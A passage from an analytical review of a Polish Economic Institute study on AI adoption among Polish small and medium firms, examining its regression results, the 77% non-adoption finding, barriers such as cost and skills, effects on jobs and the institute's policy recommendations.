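A positive coefficient means that the trait goes with higher odds, and a negative one means lower odds. The odds are multiplied by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.7 therefore doubles the odds, which would lift the firm in the example from 16% to about 28%. If the trait is a count, such as the number of digital tools, the odds double with each extra tool, so two more tools would lift the same firm from 16% to 43%. These values are only illustrations. The institute published its coefficients as points on a chart, without a table of numbers, and its text gives only their direction.

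| Trait | Comparison | Link with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Digital tools | More tools, and more activities that use them | Positive |
| Digital skills | Higher skills of the respondent | Positive |
| Market | Growing rather than shrinking, in the respondent's view | Positive |
| Trading partners | International customers or suppliers rather than only local ones | Positive |
| Size | More than one person rather than one | Negative |
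| Industry, ownership, demographic traits, selling to firms or to consumers | Various | Not significant |

The link between AI use and the number of digital tools a firm uses may partly result from how the tools were counted. The survey's list of tools included AI, and Lesiak and colleagues do not say whether they left it out of the count. If they counted it, using AI automatically raised a firm's total by one. The number of activities for which a firm uses digital tools, such as bookkeeping or marketing, does not have this problem.

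The paper also overgeneralizes its result on skills. It describes firms whose "employees and owners" have better digital skills, but the variable in the model covers only the decision-makers interviewed by phone, who rated their own ability with text, spreadsheets, presentations and databases. The result therefore provides little evidence about their staff's skills.

A trait with a non-significant result may still be relevant. After weighting, only about 4% of the firms had any foreign capital, which would be about 26 of 650. With so few, a real effect of ownership could easily fail to reach significance in the model, so the result does not contradict the link between foreign ownership and AI investment in the institute's telephone survey.

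The number of AI users is also small for such a detailed model. The chart has 21 coefficients, or about five AI users for each, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. Eight of the coefficients are for combinations of customers and suppliers, and some of these combinations must contain very few AI users, since only about 23 had mainly international customers. Two of the eight labels also appear twice in the chart, presumably in place of the labels for the two combinations with local customers.

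Even a precise estimate would not show what causes firms to adopt AI. An owner who enjoys technology may have good digital skills, buy many tools and try AI, without any of these causing the others. Among AI users, 66% expected their revenue to grow over the next three years, compared with 44% of other firms. AI may help firms grow, growing firms may be able to afford to experiment, or optimists may be more willing to try new things. A survey that contacts each firm only once cannot separate these explanations.

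### Why one-person firms were likelier to use AI

AI use rises steeply with firm size in the official statistics, but in the model, firms with more than one person were less likely to use AI than one-person firms. To explain the difference, Lesiak and colleagues point to freelancers and IT specialists, who can try a chatbot without asking permission or paying for a complicated installation. The two surveys also differ in coverage and definition.

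This explanation is reasonable, but it can't include IT contractors who serve one company full-time, because the survey excluded self-employed people who work for a single client.

The result is probably surprising partly because the regression controls for other traits. Medium firms in the survey had the highest rate of AI use, 20%, compared with 16% of micro firms and 14.7% of small ones. But medium firms also tend to have more digital tools and more foreign partners, which the regression accounts for separately. The negative coefficient for size means that a one-person firm was more likely to use AI than a larger firm with the same tools, skills and partners, not that freelancers as a group used AI more than medium firms did.

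### The 77% who would not adopt AI unless they had to

The paper's most quoted finding is that 77% of firms without AI do not intend to adopt it. These firms chose the conditional answer "if it isn't necessary, I won't introduce AI at all". Another 19% planned to introduce AI at an unspecified time and 4% within 12 months. Since 84% of firms did not use AI, the 77% comes to about 65% of all firms.

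KPMG reports a slightly different split of 80%, 16% and 5%. It weighted the answers by firm size and industry, while the institute probably did not.

Firms were about as reluctant to adopt other technology. Among those without cloud services, 77% would not introduce them unless they had to. The share was 83% for online shops and 89% for communication tools such as video calls. The finding on AI therefore reflects a general attitude to new tools in early 2024, with little sign of particular resistance to AI. Lesiak and colleagues infer from it that Polish firms do not currently see the benefits of investing in AI, yet 74% of firms in the same survey agreed that they saw benefits in digital tools.

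The three published answers also don't include "undecided". The later study that found 23% of firms using AI did offer that option, and the figures in its summary report, EEN (2026), imply that 35% of the firms without AI chose it, while 48% saw no potential in AI. That study covered only industries well suited to AI, but its results suggest that some of the 77% had not made up their minds.

Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny stated in the headline of a September 2025 press release that fewer than one in six firms used AI and "the rest" did not plan to. In the text, it reported that 77% of the firms not using AI had no plans to, which leaves almost a quarter that did. The answers dated from early 2024 and were already a year and a half old. Poland Insight's *Polish SMEs Still Lag Behind in Artificial Intelligence Implementation* later repeated the 77% in the present tense, without mentioning when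 the answers were collected.

The rapid growth since then is consistent with the finding. The official adoption rate rose from 5.9% in 2024 to 17.8% in 2026, which means that a net one in eight or so of the firms without AI adopted it. In the ministry survey, almost one in four non-users had planned to adopt it. The two surveys cover firms of different sizes, but growth on this scale could have happened without any unwilling firms changing their minds.

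### Cost, skills, data and lack of need

The ministry survey had two questions about obstacles, both about digital tools in general. One went to 250 firms that did not want any tools beyond those they were required to have. The other was about difficulties in introducing new tools. Respondents could give several answers.

| Answer | Why the 250 firms would not go further | Difficulties with new tools |
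|---|---|---|
| No need | 80% | 6% |
| Too expensive, or not enough money | 14% | 15% |
| Staff lack skills or need training | 6% | 11% |
| Poor digital infrastructure | 5% | 8% |
| Worries about data security or digital threats | 4% | 4% |
| No difficulties | – | 45% |

Lesiak and colleagues found that 18% of firms that don't use AI and 10% of those that do called digital tools too expensive (roughly 98 non-users and 11 users). The 8-point gap has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so it is probably real but may be small. In the press release, Witczak said that "one in five" non-users named cost as the main obstacle, but firms were not asked for a main obstacle, and 18% is a little less than one in five.

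More than four in five non-users did not mention cost, and those who did may have been thinking of a new accounting system. Cost matters much less for a free chatbot but remains a plausible obstacle to custom-built AI, which the survey did not ask about separately. Lesiak and colleagues suggest that a shortage of skills is partly a cost problem, since training and recruitment cost money. But staff also need time to learn, which even a firm with the budget may lack.

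**Skills.** The institute's newer figures, from the December 2025 survey behind Witczak's August 2026 note, do concern AI. WBJ reported that 28.8% of SMEs named missing skills as a barrier to adopting AI, 16.5% had almost no digital skills and 41.1% invested nothing in human capital, such as training, in 2025. The base appears to be all the SMEs surveyed, including those already using AI. If AI use among them was near the official 7%, counting only non-users would hardly change the result.

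The institute's best evidence for any single barrier is that 28.8% of SMEs named skills, though most did not. The lack of training is harder to interpret. It may prevent firms from using AI, or firms may not train people because they see no use for the technology.

Self-assessments can also change quickly. The share of Polish SMEs that rated their readiness for AI as low fell from 43% to 22% in half a year, according to infoWire.pl's *AI już nie taki straszne. Tylko 22% firm nisko ocenia swoją gotowość* (2026), a press release from the leasing company EFL. Only 12% rated their readiness as high or very high. The problem is not unique to Poland. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 SMEs in 12 countries, found that skills gaps, lack of time and maintenance costs held back the use of digital tools, although the sample was not representative.

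Data problems can keep a firm from using AI if it lacks usable records, keeps them in systems that do not connect, or fears that confidential information will leak. The institute's September 2025 paper does not measure these problems, and how much they hold back Polish firms as a whole is unknown. The nearest evidence in the ministry survey is the 4% of unwilling firms that worried about data security, and most of the firms in that group had already decided that they needed no further tools. Problems with data often appear only once a firm tries to build something. EEN describes the firms most advanced in AI as having integrated data systems, which suggests that data may matter more for ambitious projects than for chatbots.

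Lack of need was a far more common reason for rejecting further tools than any practical obstacle. Of the firms that had already rejected them, 80% felt no need for them, but these unwilling firms made up only about 40% of the weighted sample. About 32% of all firms were therefore unwilling and felt no need, compared with about 6% that were unwilling and blamed cost.

Some owners who see no need for AI may be right, since a small repair shop with a full order book, for example, might gain little from it. Others may not know what the tools can do, and 65% of surveyed firms admitted they could make more use of the digital tools available. In KPMG's summary, lack of need comes first among the barriers named by firms, while lack of money comes first among those named by ministries, agencies and non-governmental organisations. People who design support programmes seem more likely than business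 owners to blame a lack of money.

### What 15 firms said about using AI

The institute conducted 15 interviews in May and June 2025, all with firms that already used AI, so the interviews show how firms can adopt it but not why others hold back.

Where staff led the adoption of AI, curiosity could be enough reason to try it. A manager in the hotel and restaurant industry said the firm had wanted to see what it could gain, and nothing stood in the way because some tools were free. Other firms felt pressure from outside. The head of a film company felt there had been no choice, and a product manager at a large entertainment company called AI a minimum requirement rather than an advantage. These accounts suggest that, for the 77%, "having to" might mean adopting AI after a competitor or customer has made it normal.

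Interviewees most often mentioned saving time as a benefit. A director at an advertising firm described spending less time finding clients and preparing reports, presentations, graphics and video. Financial gains were mostly not yet visible, and one company president hoped to see savings within three years. Lesiak and colleagues found almost no disappointment, but they had not interviewed any firm that had tried AI and given it up.

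### Jobs

The head of human resources at a medium-sized IT firm gave the clearest account of an effect on jobs. The firm had largely given up junior and testing posts and was hiring only senior people who could check the AI's output. It had also lowered its planned headcount up to 2030. At a manufacturing firm, AI took over a task that required constant attention, and the company moved the workers to other departments without cutting their pay.

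The official figures cover more firms but are older. Statistics Poland's survey of 5,642 industrial firms uses data from 2023. Only 3% of the firms, about 170, used AI, and 5% of those, around eight or nine, reported cutting posts in some departments because of it. The question also misses posts that a company never fills, so the IT firm that stopped hiring juniors could truthfully have reported no cuts.

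The institute wrote in its press release that reducing employment was not a motive for adopting AI. The evidence for this is weak. The ministry survey's list of motives for introducing digital tools had no option for reducing staff, though 14% of the firms willing to introduce such tools chose lower operating costs. The 15 interviewees might have been reluctant to tell a public institute that they wanted to cut staff.

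### The institute's recommendations

In September 2025 Lesiak and colleagues recommended developing digital skills and international cooperation, and said suitable financing and careful planning were also important. The evidence is strongest for developing skills. Skilled decision-makers were more likely to use AI, more than a quarter of SMEs later named a lack of skills as a barrier, and firms in the ministry survey requested training more often than any other form of public help, at 24%. But evidence that training leads to adoption is missing. A trial could test this by offering courses to randomly chosen firms and then comparing them with the rest.

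Grants for innovative tools were the second most common request, at 21%, but KPMG's division of the firms into six groups suggests that money would help only some of them. About 9% were ambitious but lacked knowledge and funds. Another 20% wanted to do more and did not see cost as a major obstacle, but they lacked time and knew little about the available support. The largest group, a third of all firms, had no interest in further tools. These firms mentioned tight budgets, but a grant would not give their owners a reason to want AI. KPMG concluded that support should above all show firms the financial benefits of digital tools, which fits the answers about need better than a general subsidy would.

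International cooperation is the weakest of the proposals. Lesiak and colleagues reason that it could encourage AI adoption because foreign partners often expect new technology, as the institute had found in earlier work on robots. But the regression cannot show that a firm that starts exporting will then adopt AI, and helping firms export is an indirect way to promote a tool that many can try for free.

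In its June 2025 report on AI strategy, the institute urged Poland to adopt a new national strategy, tie AI to industrial policy and prioritise domestic technology to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It also warned, according to Notes from Poland, that Polish companies might lose market share to foreign competitors that modernise faster. Many owners surveyed consider AI investment unimportant, but the surveys contain no evidence that the lack of a strategy is the reason. Across the EU, AI use rose more in 2025 than in the previous three years together, and IES names the spread of generative AI tools, which are cheap and easy to use, as an important reason.

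A strategy could still help the state coordinate its programmes. In the ministry survey, 58% of firms disagreed that public administration supports small and medium firms in adopting digital tools. How much a strategy helped would depend on its details. PIIT (2025), the Polish chamber of the IT and telecommunications industry, called the choice of key areas in the government's draft AI policy superficial and disappointing, even though the draft cited a report by the institute. Favouring domestic technology is also a different aim from increasing adoption and can conflict with it, because steering firms towards a Polish tool could slow adoption if a foreign one is cheaper or better.
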